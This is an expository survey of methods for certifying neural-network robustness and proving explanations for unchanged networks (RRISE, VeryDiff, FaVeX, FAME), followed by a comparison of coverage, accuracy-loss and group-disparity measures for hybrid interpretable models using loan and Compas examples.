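
Running a network on thousands of noisy copies of each image is slow. The ACES tests took 23.8 hours for 500 ImageNet images on one graphics card, or nearly three minutes per image. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) moves most of this work to the training stage.

They classify 10,000 noisy copies of every training image in advance and record the share assigned to each class. A surrogate network then learns to predict these shares from the original image. It starts as a copy of the classifier, and training changes only its last part. After training, the surrogate runs once per image, and the formula for R turns its highest predicted share into a radius.

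If the predicted share is too high, the radius will be too large, so the method calibrates the predictions. For each image in a separate calibration set, the researchers use noisy copies to calculate a lower limit for the true share, then subtract that limit from the surrogate's prediction. They choose δ so that a set proportion of these differences, about 75% in the main experiments, are no larger than δ, and they subtract δ from every later prediction. For example, if δ is 0.04 and the surrogate predicts 0.88, the calculation uses 0.84. At a noise level of 0.25, this gives a radius of about 0.25.

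In the theorem, β is the allowed chance of error from the noisy samples, and γ is the allowed share of cases in which δ is too small. For a new image of the same kind as the calibration images, the reduced prediction is no higher than the true share with probability at least 1 − β − γ. If the reduced prediction is above one half, then with the same probability the surrogate's class matches the majority vote, and the vote stays the same within the stated radius.

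The main experiments compared this with ordinary sampling, counting every correct answer with a radius above zero:

| Dataset | Noise level | Certified accuracy, sampling | Certified accuracy, RRISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.25 | 87.63% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 70.88% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 34.75% | 33.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 27.98% | 27.43% |

RRISE loses less than one percentage point on each dataset while replacing 10,000 runs of the network with one. It takes less computation than full sampling, including preparation, after 50,000 to 100,000 images. Park and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 it needs about 180,000 to 210,000 images to break even with two methods that use fewer samples for easy images. However, dividing the computation used for preparation by the computation saved per image gives only about 70,000 to 85,000.

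However, both columns of certified accuracy allow a 25% chance of error, compared with 0.1% in ACES. For RRISE, the 25% is an average over all images, including those without a certificate, so if half of all images received certificates, half of those certificates could overstate the radius without violating the theorem. Allowing less error increases δ, which shrinks the radii and can remove some certificates.

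A more serious limitation is that the certificate applies to the majority vote, while the surrogate gives the answers. If someone alters an image within the certified radius, the vote would stay the same, but the surrogate's answer could change. The calibration can't rule this out, because it relies on new images resembling the calibration images, and an attacker can search for exceptions. To get the full protection, the system would have to take the vote on each image it receives, which requires the sampling that the surrogate avoids. RRISE is therefore better suited to estimating how robust a smoothed classifier is than to replacing the classifier where tampering is a concern.

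*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by replacing the conventional sampling procedure with a calculation. It approximates the network near each image by a linear function and calculates how noise would affect the output. On CIFAR-10, its reported certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5 is 84.3%, compared with 60.4% for an earlier method with the same type of noise. Distance here is the sum of all changes to the color values, so these figures can't be compared with those for Euclidean distances. The linear approximation can differ from the network, so a radius calculated this way is a guarantee only if it allows for that error.

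## Proving explanations for a large network left unchanged

Brassart and Simon's approximators, the rule lists and the certified image networks all take over decisions from a larger model, so some answers may change. A bank that has already tested and approved a large network may not accept these changes. A small model can then serve only as a surrogate, and a proof about it applies to the network only if we also prove how the two are related. We can instead prove explanations for the large network itself, one decision at a time.

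### When a surrogate's proof applies

Suppose we have proved that a surrogate approves every applicant with collateral. To conclude that the large network approves them too, we need to know that

if s(x) = 1, then m(x) = 1, for every input x in X.

Here s is the surrogate, m is the network, and X is the set of inputs the claim covers. The network must approve everyone the surrogate approves, but it may approve others too. As with an approximator and the global model, any sufficient reason for the surrogate's approval is then also sufficient for the network's, though a minimal reason may not stay minimal.

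If the condition holds for all inputs, the bank could combine s and m with Brassart and Simon's maximum without changing any decision, because the maximum would always equal m. To explain refusals too, the bank would need a second surrogate and the opposite condition, that the network outputs no wherever this surrogate does.

Distilling the network into a surrogate can make the condition hold for most inputs, but someone still has to prove that it does. Brassart and Simon leave this distillation to future work. A heavy penalty on false approvals would also help. Here an approval counts as false when the large network's decision differs.

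With few yes/no features, we can check every input. Titanic's features allow 65,536 combinations, and Compas's allow 262,144. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes such a check for parts of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The check compares a surrogate with the original part on every input in a finite set, then compares a short program with the surrogate. If both comparisons hold for every input in the set, the program matches the original part on that set, but we learn nothing about other inputs.

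Once we have the large network's answer for every input, we can build a decision diagram of that network directly. On Titanic and Compas, a designer could therefore analyze the main network exactly, without a surrogate or approximator. Adult has about 10³⁴ input combinations, which is too many to enumerate.

### Why agreement on test data is not enough

If the surrogate and the network agree on all 10,000 applications in a test, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 0.03% of similar applications. The surrogate then predicts the network's answers well, but a sufficient reason has to hold for unusual applicants too. For example, the network might refuse people with collateral who moved house four times in the past year. "Collateral" would then not be a sufficient reason for any of the network's approvals, but a test that included no such person would not reveal this. Checking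 that both models approve the current applicant wouldn't reveal it either, because the reason is also a claim about other applicants.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) also point out that when earlier methods computed formal explanations on surrogates, the guarantees did not necessarily hold for the original model.

Methods that test an explanation by sampling have a similar weakness. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) examined two of them, Anchors and SIS, which look for a set of pixels that seems to fix the network's answer. Even though the other pixels could change only very slightly, just 25% of the explanations from Anchors and 22% of those from SIS were sufficient to fix the answer on handwritten digits. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the figures were 3% and 0%.

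### Using a proved error bound

A limit on the difference between the two models' scores can replace the yes/no condition. Let s(x) and m(x) now be the scores before the models turn them into a decision, and suppose we have proved that

|s(x) − m(x)| ≤ e for every x in X.

If the surrogate's score is always within e of the network's, then whenever the surrogate's score is more than e above the approval threshold, the network's score is above the threshold too. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.50 and e is 0.10. If the surrogate gives every applicant with collateral at least 0.65, the network gives them at least 0.55, so collateral is a sufficient reason for the network's approval. If the surrogate gives everyone with a steady income and a clean record at least 0.57, the network might give some of them only 0.47, so that reason is sufficient for the surrogate but not proven for the network.

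When a network chooses the class with the highest score, the approximator's winning margin must be more than twice the possible error in each score to guarantee that the original network makes the same choice. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for pruned networks, which are copies with some parts removed. Suppose the pruned copy scores "cat" 0.5 points above "dog" and each score can be off by 0.3. In the original network, "cat" could be 0.3 lower and "dog" 0.3 higher, which would reverse the order. A margin above 0.6 rules this out.

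To prove such a bound, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) joins a full network and a small part of it into one "Siamese" network that outputs the scores of both. A verifier then checks that the two scores for the correct class differ by at most a set tolerance for every input near a given one. This does not prove that the full network and the part make the same decision, because their scores for other classes could differ by more.

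### Proving that two networks agree

A proof of this kind involves the large network, so it can be as hard as verifying that network directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding an input for which two ReLU networks choose different classes is NP-complete. Researchers already knew that finding an input for which the outputs differ by more than a set amount is NP-complete. A surrogate is therefore worthwhile only if comparing it with the large network is easier than the worst case, or if one comparison supports many later proofs.

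Their tool, VeryDiff, makes the comparison easier when the two networks have similar weights. Suppose a neuron in one network multiplies its input by 2.0, the matching neuron in the other multiplies it by 1.9, and the input is between 0 and 10. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 20, and the second's between 0 and 19. From these ranges alone, the difference could be from −19 to 20. But both neurons receive the same input, so the difference is 0.1 times that input, or at most 1. VeryDiff tracks such differences through all the layers, and if the final bound is too loose, it splits the set of inputs in half and tries again on each half.

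Two networks with close scores can still make different decisions, for example when one gives two classes 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Requiring equal decisions everywhere is usually too strict, because pruning a network nearly always changes some of its answers. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the first network's confidence is at least δ. If δ = 0.9, that network's top score before conversion to probabilities must be at least ln 9 (about 2.2) above every other score.

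This is close to the condition we need for a surrogate. If the surrogate is the first network and outputs yes only when it is at least 90% confident, a proof from VeryDiff would show that the large network also outputs yes in all those cases. Teuber and colleagues instead put the original network first, because they trust its confidence and want to know whether a pruned copy agrees with it. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such guarantees, while a leading general verifier proved 18.

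A distilled approximator would probably benefit much less, because it has its own weights and usually fewer neurons. Pruning the existing network may be a better way to get a provable surrogate than training a small one separately.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses an easier case, in which two programs are meant to carry out the same computation but with the operations and weights arranged differently. Its tool matches equivalent pieces of the two programs until it has connected their outputs. This method can't work for a surrogate that only approximates the network.

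### Shrinking the network for one decision

Bassan and colleagues build the small network from the large one in a way that guarantees the relationship between them, so no separate comparison is needed. They hold some of an image's pixels fixed, let each of the rest change by a small amount, and ask whether the network's answer can change.

For this set of images, their program calculates a range for the output of every neuron. Some outputs barely vary. Suppose three neurons always output between 0.95 and 1, and the next neuron multiplies these outputs by 2, −1 and 3. Their combined contribution is then between 3.75 and 4.05. The program deletes the three neurons and adds this range to the next neuron's input instead. After many such steps, the network is much smaller, and it outputs a range for each class instead of a single score.

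The original network's scores always lie within these ranges. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the original network must also classify every image in the set as "stop sign". The fixed pixels are therefore a sufficient reason for the original network's decision. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) shows how to write this kind of argument so that a separate program can check both the reduction and the proof about the reduced network.

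Overlapping ranges do not prove that the answer can change, because the ranges might just be too wide. Stopping there would give a sufficient reason that includes unnecessary pixels.

### Refining the network until the reason is minimal

To remove the unnecessary pixels, the program goes through them one at a time and asks whether it can let each one vary as well:

1. It reduces the network, at first to 10% of its neurons, and tries to prove that the answer stays the same.
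2. If the proof succeeds, it drops the pixel from the explanation.
3. If the proof fails, it looks for an altered image that changes the reduced network's answer and runs the original network on that image.
4. If the original network's answer changes too, the pixel has to stay.
5. Otherwise, it restores some of the deleted neurons and tries again, if necessary with the full network.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has three inputs and two classes, using a simplified way of merging neurons. With inputs 2 and 3 fixed, the reduced network gives class 1 a score between 12 and 28 and class 2 a score between 31 and 59, so the two inputs are a sufficient reason for class 2. With only input 3 fixed, the ranges become 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap. After the program restores one neuron, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55 and no longer overlap, so input 3 is sufficient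 by itself.

The program finds the same minimal reason as it would using only the full network, as long as it considers the pixels in the same order. It is faster because the small networks settle many of the pixels. The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The sizes in the table are averages for runs that stopped at a time limit of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and 10,000 for GTSRB.

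| Dataset | Pixels in the image | Pixels in the reason, full network only | Pixels in the reason, with reduction | Time to finish, full network only | Time to finish, with reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 409 | 204 | 3.5 min | 2.0 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 449 | 308 | 31 min | 20 min |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 502 | 231 | 6.5 h | 2.8 h |

The smaller reasons result from the time limits. With unlimited time, both methods would reach the same reason, so the gain is the 36% to 56% reduction in computing time.

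These reasons are also weaker than those read from a decision diagram, which hold whatever values the other features take. These are guaranteed only when the other pixels change by at most 0.01 on MNIST and GTSRB, and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. If color values run from 0 to 1, as usual, 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files. The CIFAR-10 guarantee then covers no other ordinary image file, because any two different images on that scale differ by at least one full step in some color value.

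### When the verifier runs out of time

A reason is guaranteed to be minimal only if the verifier can settle every question about the full network, and on large networks the verifier often runs out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) defines a kind of explanation that accounts for these timeouts and presents an algorithm, FaVeX, that computes it on the full network.

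Earlier methods add a pixel to the explanation whenever the verifier reaches no conclusion about it, and hold it fixed from then on. FaVeX can instead sort the pixels into three groups. Pixels in the first group can all vary together without changing the answer. For pixels in the second group, the verifier has found an altered image that changes the answer. The third group contains the undecided pixels, which FaVeX lets vary in later searches. This makes it easier to find altered images that change the answer.

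The second and third groups together are still a sufficient reason. De Palma and colleagues call the result "verifier-optimal" because it depends on what the verifier can prove. If the verifier always reaches a conclusion, the third group is empty and the reason is minimal.

But a pixel in the second group may be unnecessary, because the verifier may have reached a different answer by also changing undecided pixels that are fixed in the final reason. This happens in the paper's example, a small network for breast cancer data with nine features. The older definition gives features 6, 7 and 9 as the reason and proves that feature 8 can vary. The new definition puts feature 8 in the second group, because the verifier finds a different answer when feature 7 can vary too.

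FaVeX also saves time by testing many pixels at once before testing them individually, reusing the case distinctions from the previous proof, and starting each search for an altered image from the most promising image of the previous search. On a digit network with only 20 ReLUs, this reduced the average time from 183 to 21 seconds without changing the size of the reasons.

The larger networks had about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs. FaVeX computed both kinds of explanation for them:

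| Network and data | Explanation | Pixels with a proven change of answer | Undecided pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 ReLUs, MNIST | Older definition | 0 | 248 | 45 min |
| | Verifier-optimal | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| 25,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | Older definition | 0 | 461 | 150 min |
| | Verifier-optimal | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| 230,000 ReLUs, MNIST | Older definition | 0 | 452 | 239 min |
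| | Verifier-optimal | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| 230,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | Older definition | 0 | 731 | 425 min |
| | Verifier-optimal | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

De Palma and colleagues say that proving an explanation takes about an hour per image on networks with tens of millions of parameters. The largest network they tested has 17.2 million, and they averaged its times over only three images. Its designers had also trained it to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of that size would probably take longer.

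The new definition does not make the explanations smaller. On the largest network, the reason includes 58% of the pixels in a digit and 72% in a CIFAR-10 image. FaVeX allowed much larger changes than Bassan and colleagues did, up to 0.25 per pixel on MNIST, so the sizes are not directly comparable. Still, few people would learn much from a list of 733 pixels. The pixels with a proven change of answer may be more informative. In one example, they cover a small part of a digit and show how it could turn into another digit.

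### Freeing many pixels at once

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, assesses many pixels together instead of checking each one separately. It calculates the winning class's lead over each other class, and how much each pixel could reduce that lead in the worst case. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 5 points, and four pixels could reduce the lead by at most 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 points. The first three can vary together, because they reduce the lead by at most 4.5 points. All four could reduce it by up to 7.5 points, so proving that each pixel is harmless by itself is not enough to let several vary at once.

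FAME tries to free as many pixels as possible while keeping the predicted class's score above every other class's. With two classes, it can do this by freeing the pixels with the smallest effects first. With more classes, finding the best selection is NP-hard, so FAME uses an approximation that was roughly ten times faster and came within about nine pixels of the best selection on average.

The calculated effects are upper limits, and they become less precise when more pixels can change. FAME therefore starts by capping how many pixels can change at once, frees a group of pixels, and recalculates the upper limits for the rest. Repeating this reduced the average reason from 190 pixels to 122 on one digit network, but increased it from 243 to 333 on one traffic-sign network.

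A reason from FAME is sufficient for the original network but may not be minimal, because the limits can be too conservative. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore pass each reason to VERIX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier, and count how many more pixels it can remove. The table compares VERIX+ alone, FAME alone, and FAME followed by VERIX+. Pixels could change by up to 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on GTSRB.

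| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

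The exact step removes fewer than nine pixels on average, so FAME's reasons are already close to minimal. The paper's text gives larger average distances from minimal for both digit networks, 44 and 104 pixels. But these numbers match the table's column for the pixels the exact step still had to consider, most of which turned out to be necessary.

A nearly minimal reason can still be far from the smallest possible one. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME's reason is smaller than the minimal one VERIX+ finds on its own, but on the fully connected network it is larger, even after the exact step. As in the bank example, the result depends on which features the method removes first.

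### What unchanged decisions cost

These methods can explain a decision for any class, so a refused applicant could also get a proved reason. The large network still makes every decision, so its accuracy stays the same, and it can use exact ages and incomes instead of yes/no features.

This approach requires a new computation for every decision. If each takes 74 minutes, one graphics card could explain about 19 decisions a day. With a compiled approximator, the slow step happens only once.

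The limit on how far features can change is a bigger problem for a bank. If "has collateral" is 0 or 1, a change of 0.01 can never turn one into the other, so the applicant learns nothing about that feature from a guarantee that covers only such small changes. The bank would have to let each free feature take any value from 0 to 1. That would give sufficient reasons in the full sense, but the calculated ranges would be much wider and more proofs would fail. Boumazouza and colleagues note that FAME's main algorithms can handle yes/no features, but their experiments use only images.

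## Comparing coverage figures, their cost in accuracy and who is covered

On the Adult data, Brassart and Simon report a relative coverage of 94%, while the rule lists of HybridCORELS reach a transparency of about 70%. The rule lists still make more of the decisions, because the approximator with 94% relative coverage makes only about 55% of them. To compare two coverage figures, we need to know which cases were counted and what total they were divided by.

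### One system with six coverage figures

Suppose a bank combines one approximator with a main network by taking the maximum of their outputs. The approximator approves anyone who has at least two of these three: collateral, a steady income, and a clean record. The counts are ten times those in the first loan example, which had 100 applicants.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
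| Approved by the approximator | 240 | 30 | 270 |
| Approved by the main network only | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Refused | 100 | 540 | 640 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 people the approximator approves, 150 meet all three conditions. It would still approve them if any one entry in their records changed.

| Measure | What it counts | What it divides by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative coverage | Good applicants the approximator approves (240) | Good applicants the whole system approves (300) | 80% |
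| Share of approvals | The approximator's approvals (270) | All approvals (360) | 75% |
| Recall of the approximator | Good applicants the approximator approves (240) | All good applicants (400) | 60% |
| Share of possible inputs | Possible records the approximator would approve | All possible records | 50% |
| Transparency | The approximator's approvals (270) | All applicants (1,000) | 27% |
| Certified selection rate | Approvals that survive any one change (150) | All applicants (1,000) | 15% |

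All six figures are correct. The 27% figure is relevant to an applicant who wants to know the chance of getting a verifiable decision, and the 75% figure to an auditor who reviews only approvals. The 50% figure is of little use to either, because half of all possible records meet two of the three conditions but far fewer real applicants do.

The bank also needs different information for each measure. It can calculate transparency on the day it makes the decisions. For relative coverage, it has to wait to see which approved applicants repay. It may never find out the approximator's recall, because that depends on whether the people the bank refused would have repaid.

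Error rates have the same ambiguity. The approximator's 30 wrong approvals are 11% of its own decisions but only 3% of all applicants. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the first figure selective risk and the second generalized risk. Selective risk is the right figure for someone who has to rely on a covered decision. Generalized risk is the chance that the next applicant will get a wrong decision from the approximator, so a bank can lower it just by covering fewer people.

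### What coverage costs in accuracy

Suppose rules or a small network take over a share c of all cases from a black box. Let s be their accuracy on those cases, b the black box's accuracy on the same cases, and u the black box's accuracy on the rest. The black box alone would have an accuracy of cb + (1 − c)u, and the combined system has cs + (1 − c)u. The part with u cancels, so

accuracy lost = c(b − s).

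The loss in overall accuracy is the coverage times the main network's accuracy advantage on the covered cases. In the bank example, the approximator decides 240 of its 270 cases correctly, or 88.9%. If the main network would have decided 250 of them correctly, or 92.6%, its advantage is 3.7 percentage points. Multiplying that by the 27% coverage gives a loss of one percentage point, or ten more errors per 1,000 applicants.

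We can also use the formula in reverse to find an advantage that nobody reported. On Spambase, a collection of emails, the rules of Frost and colleagues decide 90.6% of emails and lower accuracy from 95.6% to 94.4%. Dividing the loss of 1.2 points by 0.906 gives the black box an advantage of about 1.3 points on the emails the rules decide. This is a net figure, so out of 1,000 emails, the rules may have made 12 errors that the black box would have avoided, or they may have made 40 such errors and avoided 28 that the black box would have made. An organization that has already approved its black box would want to know which, because it has not reviewed any of the changed answers.

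A small loss is therefore weak evidence that the simple model is good. A loss of 0.1 points could come from rules that cover half the cases and are almost as accurate as the black box, or from rules that cover 1% and are ten points less accurate. The loss is negative if the rules are more accurate than the black box on the cases they cover, as it was for some of the Compas models in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*.

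The formula assumes that the black box gives the same answers on the remaining cases in both systems. That is true when a designer adds rules to a finished black box, but not when the black box trains after the rules or approximators, as in Brassart and Simon's sequential training. If its accuracy on the remaining cases is v instead of u, the loss is c(b − s) + (1 − c)(u − v). To separate the two terms, we would need the accuracy of both black boxes on both groups of cases, but Brassart and Simon give only totals.

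### Accuracy at every level of coverage

Most of these systems have a setting that raises or lowers coverage, such as the number of rules or the penalty for a wrong yes. Methods from selective prediction can be used to compare systems across all their settings. In selective prediction, a model gives each case a confidence score and answers only if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually lets in more errors. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a model's performance with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate on the answered cases against coverage. An accuracy-coverage curve plots accuracy instead.

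Suppose a model answers ten cases, and we rank its answers from most to least confident. The fourth, seventh and tenth answers are wrong, and the rest are right.

| Coverage | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on covered cases | 100% | 75% | 83% | 71% | 78% | 70% |
| Best possible accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 70% |

The bottom row is an upper bound that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses as a benchmark. It gives the accuracy the model would have if it were more confident in all its correct answers than in any of its wrong ones. If a is the accuracy on all cases, the bound is 100% up to a coverage of a, and a/c at any higher coverage c.

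The model is 25 points below the bound at 40% coverage and exactly on it at 90%. Anyone who saw only the 90% result would think the model's confidence perfectly predicted its errors, although its fourth most confident answer was wrong. A single point can also mislead in the other direction. Two systems with different coverage can't be ranked from one point each. If one is 95% accurate on 50% of cases and another is 90% accurate on 80% of them, we don't know which would be more accurate at the same coverage.

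Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to several causes, including cases that the available facts don't settle, a model that is too simple, and confidence scores that rank the cases wrongly. A common remedy for bad confidence scores is to rescale them so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. This usually barely improves the curve, because it leaves the order of the cases almost unchanged.

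Frost and colleagues plot accuracy-coverage curves for their rules by adding one rule at a time. Accuracy tends to fall as coverage grows because their algorithm picks the most reliable rules first. Brassart and Simon report coverage at a single penalty on three of their four datasets, once with one approximator and once with three, so each training method has only two points of a curve on those datasets.

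Every curve ends at 100% coverage, where the component decides every case. Even a component that ignores its input can reach this coverage. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* notes that the search in HybridCORELS can start from a single rule that gives everyone the most common answer, which has a transparency of 1. If the bank's approximator approved everyone, it would score 100% on all six measures in the table above but make the correct decision for 40% of the applicants.

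Some researchers summarize a curve in one number by averaging selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. With ten cases and one error, moving the error from first to second place in the order of confidence lowers the average by 10 points, while moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by about 1. If we average generalized risk instead, each move lowers the average by exactly 1 point. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, the choice of average substantially changed the ranking on five.

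### A ceiling on certified coverage

Lowering a confidence threshold far enough makes a model answer every case, but a method that answers only when it has a proof cannot answer cases it fails to prove. In *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, Khosravani (2026) measured how many cases one kind of certificate covers.

The method starts with a fixed collection of images, of which someone labels a small share. One network, the encoder, turns each image into a point in space. A second, much smaller part, called the head, gives each class a score at every point. The lead of a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class, so the class with a positive lead wins. The certificate relies on two limits:

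- At each labeled image, the labeled class leads by at least a known amount m.
- A lead can't change by more than L per unit of distance between two points. This is called a Lipschitz condition.

Many heads could satisfy both limits, and together they form the version space. The system gives an image a class only if every head in the version space would assign it that class. At a distance d from a labeled image, the labeled class must lead by at least m − Ld. For example, suppose a labeled cat has m = 2 and L = 4. For an image at distance 0.3, "cat" leads by at least 2 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8, so every head outputs "cat". At distance 0.6 the guaranteed lead is −0.4, so some heads might output another class. The system then gives no answer unless another labeled image guarantees a class.

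Khosravani tested three ways of choosing the images to label. The greedy method picks images whose neighborhoods together contain as much of the collection as possible. The farthest-first method repeatedly picks the image farthest from those already chosen. The third method picks images at random. The table gives the highest certified coverage each method reached on CIFAR-10 (10,000 small photographs) and SVHN (26,032 photographs of house numbers).

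| Dataset | Share labeled | Greedy | Random | Farthest-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 80% | 51% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 85% | 85% | 42% |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 78% | 68% | 34% |
| SVHN | 5% | 61% | 84% | 58% |

With 50 labeled photographs from CIFAR-10, certified coverage can be 80% or 14%, depending on which photographs are chosen. The farthest-first method probably does badly because it selects unusual images, which have few neighbors to certify. More labels don't always help. On SVHN, the greedy method's ceiling falls from 78% to 61% with ten times as many labels. Khosravani explains that new labels also change the trained head, which changes the values of m and L.

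The certificate proves that the heads agree, but they can agree on a wrong answer. It also does not verify the encoder, which had already been trained on separate images from the same source, so the system learned from much more than the 50 labeled photographs.

Approximators have no ceiling of this kind, because a proof about an approximator holds for whatever it approves. A designer can always raise coverage by making the approximator approve more people, but wrong approvals limit how far it is useful to do so.

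### Sampling error and changes in the population

The true transparency of a system depends on everyone it will ever judge. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* points out that we can only estimate it by counting cases in a sample. For the bank's 270 covered decisions out of 1,000, the usual 95% interval is

0.27 ± 1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 1,000),

or 24.2% to 29.8%. Relative coverage is less certain, because it relies on only 300 of the applicants. The same formula gives about 4.5 points on either side of the 80%. For small groups or shares close to 0% or 100%, the Wilson interval is more reliable. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, use it for error rates within groups. Nobody can calculate such an interval for the 94% on Adult, since Brassart and Simon don't report the size of their test set.

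The interval assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the sample. If a recession cut the share of applicants who would repay from 40% to 20%, but good and bad applicants otherwise looked the same, transparency would fall to 16%, far outside the interval. Relative coverage would stay at 80%, as it stayed at 94% for Adult in the full population, so a bank that tracked only relative coverage would not notice the change.

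A recession would probably also change what good applicants look like. For example, fewer of them might have a steady income. That could change relative coverage. Testing on more applicants from before the recession would narrow the interval without making it more accurate for the new population. Rabanser and Papernot therefore list changes in the data separately from sampling error.

### Coverage in different groups

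A transparency of 27% could mean that the rules decide 27% of cases in every group of people or, with two groups of equal size, 50% in one and 4% in the other. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* defines coverage disparity as the highest coverage of any group minus the lowest, which is 46 percentage points in the second case. This measure depends only on who gets a decision from the interpretable part, not on what the decision is.

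The researchers measured disparity for four methods: hybrid rule sets, companion rule lists, and the two versions of HybridCORELS. They used the Compas and Adult datasets and 208,358 US employment records, and compared groups by age, gender and race. The black box was always a random forest.

To see what happens across many good models, they trained each method with ten settings. For each setting, they trained one model on the original training data and 1,000 more on random resamples of it, in which some records appear several times and others not at all, for a total of 10,010 models per method. They removed duplicates, sorted the models into four ranges of transparency, and in the main analysis kept only those whose training accuracy was within about 1% of the best in their range.

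Disparities were large in nearly all the comparisons and in several cases came close to 1.0. At that level, the rules decide almost every case in one group and almost none in another. This is easy to imagine for age, because the rules themselves often use it. One HybridCORELS model for Compas has these three rules:

1. If the defendant has no prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no new offense.
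2. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than five prior crimes and is between 24 and 30, predict a new offense.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has one to three prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no new offense.

No defendant under 24 can match any of these rules, so the black box decides all their cases.

For hybrid rule sets on Compas, African-American defendants generally had lower average and maximum coverage than the other groups. The researchers leave the causes to future work but suggest that correlations between race, the other features and the outcomes may be responsible. A method that never uses race could produce the same pattern if, for example, its rules mainly covered people with few prior crimes and the groups differed in their number of recorded prior crimes.

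Disparities were usually largest at intermediate transparency. In 29 of the 36 combinations of method, dataset and attribute (nine per method), disparity rose significantly toward the middle and then fell or leveled off. This happened in 34 when the researchers also included slightly less accurate models. Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. With two groups of equal size and an overall coverage of 10%, the disparity can't exceed 0.2, because at most 20% of either group can be covered. The same limit applies at 90%, while at 50% the disparity can be anything up to 1. But these upper limits don't explain why real models come so close to them.

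### Measuring the disparity

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that measures based on the largest difference between groups are too high on average, because random errors make groups look different even when they are the same. The Compas test set has about 1,443 defendants. If they belonged to three groups of equal size and the rules truly covered half of each, we would still expect to measure a disparity of about 0.04, and more if the groups were smaller. Chance can't account for disparities near 1.0, but it matters when judging whether a small one is real.

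The gap in coverage between groups also changes with the confidence threshold. Sahoo and colleagues prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. They tested three image models on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which some land birds appear in front of water and some water birds in front of land. The usual confidence score was the difference between the two highest class scores. With the threshold set for 80% overall coverage, coverage of the least-covered group was 13 to 22 percentage points lower. Using the highest class score instead reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about two points.

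On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change narrowed the gap for only two of the three models. It also raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. A score that covers groups more evenly on one dataset may therefore be a poor choice on another.

They also compared each score with the usual score plus random noise. Enough noise makes coverage equal for everyone because acceptance becomes random, but the accepted answers are then no more accurate than the rest. A fairer score is therefore useful only if it does better than adding noise. The highest class score failed to do so for one of the three models on the second dataset.

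Unequal coverage can also lead to unequal accuracy. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that withholding uncertain predictions can widen accuracy gaps, since models tend to be less certain about groups with little data. A hybrid model could widen or narrow these gaps. The formula for accuracy lost applies to each group separately, so if the black box is two points more accurate than the rules in both groups, a group with 80% coverage gets more readable decisions but loses 1.6 points of accuracy, while a group with 30% coverage loses 0.6.

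### Arbitrary coverage for individuals

Even if every group has the same coverage, chance may determine which of its members get a readable decision. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* measures this by taking all the models of similar accuracy and finding the share f of them in which the rules decide a given person's case. The person's arbitrariness is

1 − 2|f − ½|.

It is 0 if the rules decide the case in all the models or in none, and 1 if they decide it in exactly half. It is 0.2 for someone whose case the rules decide in 90% of the models.

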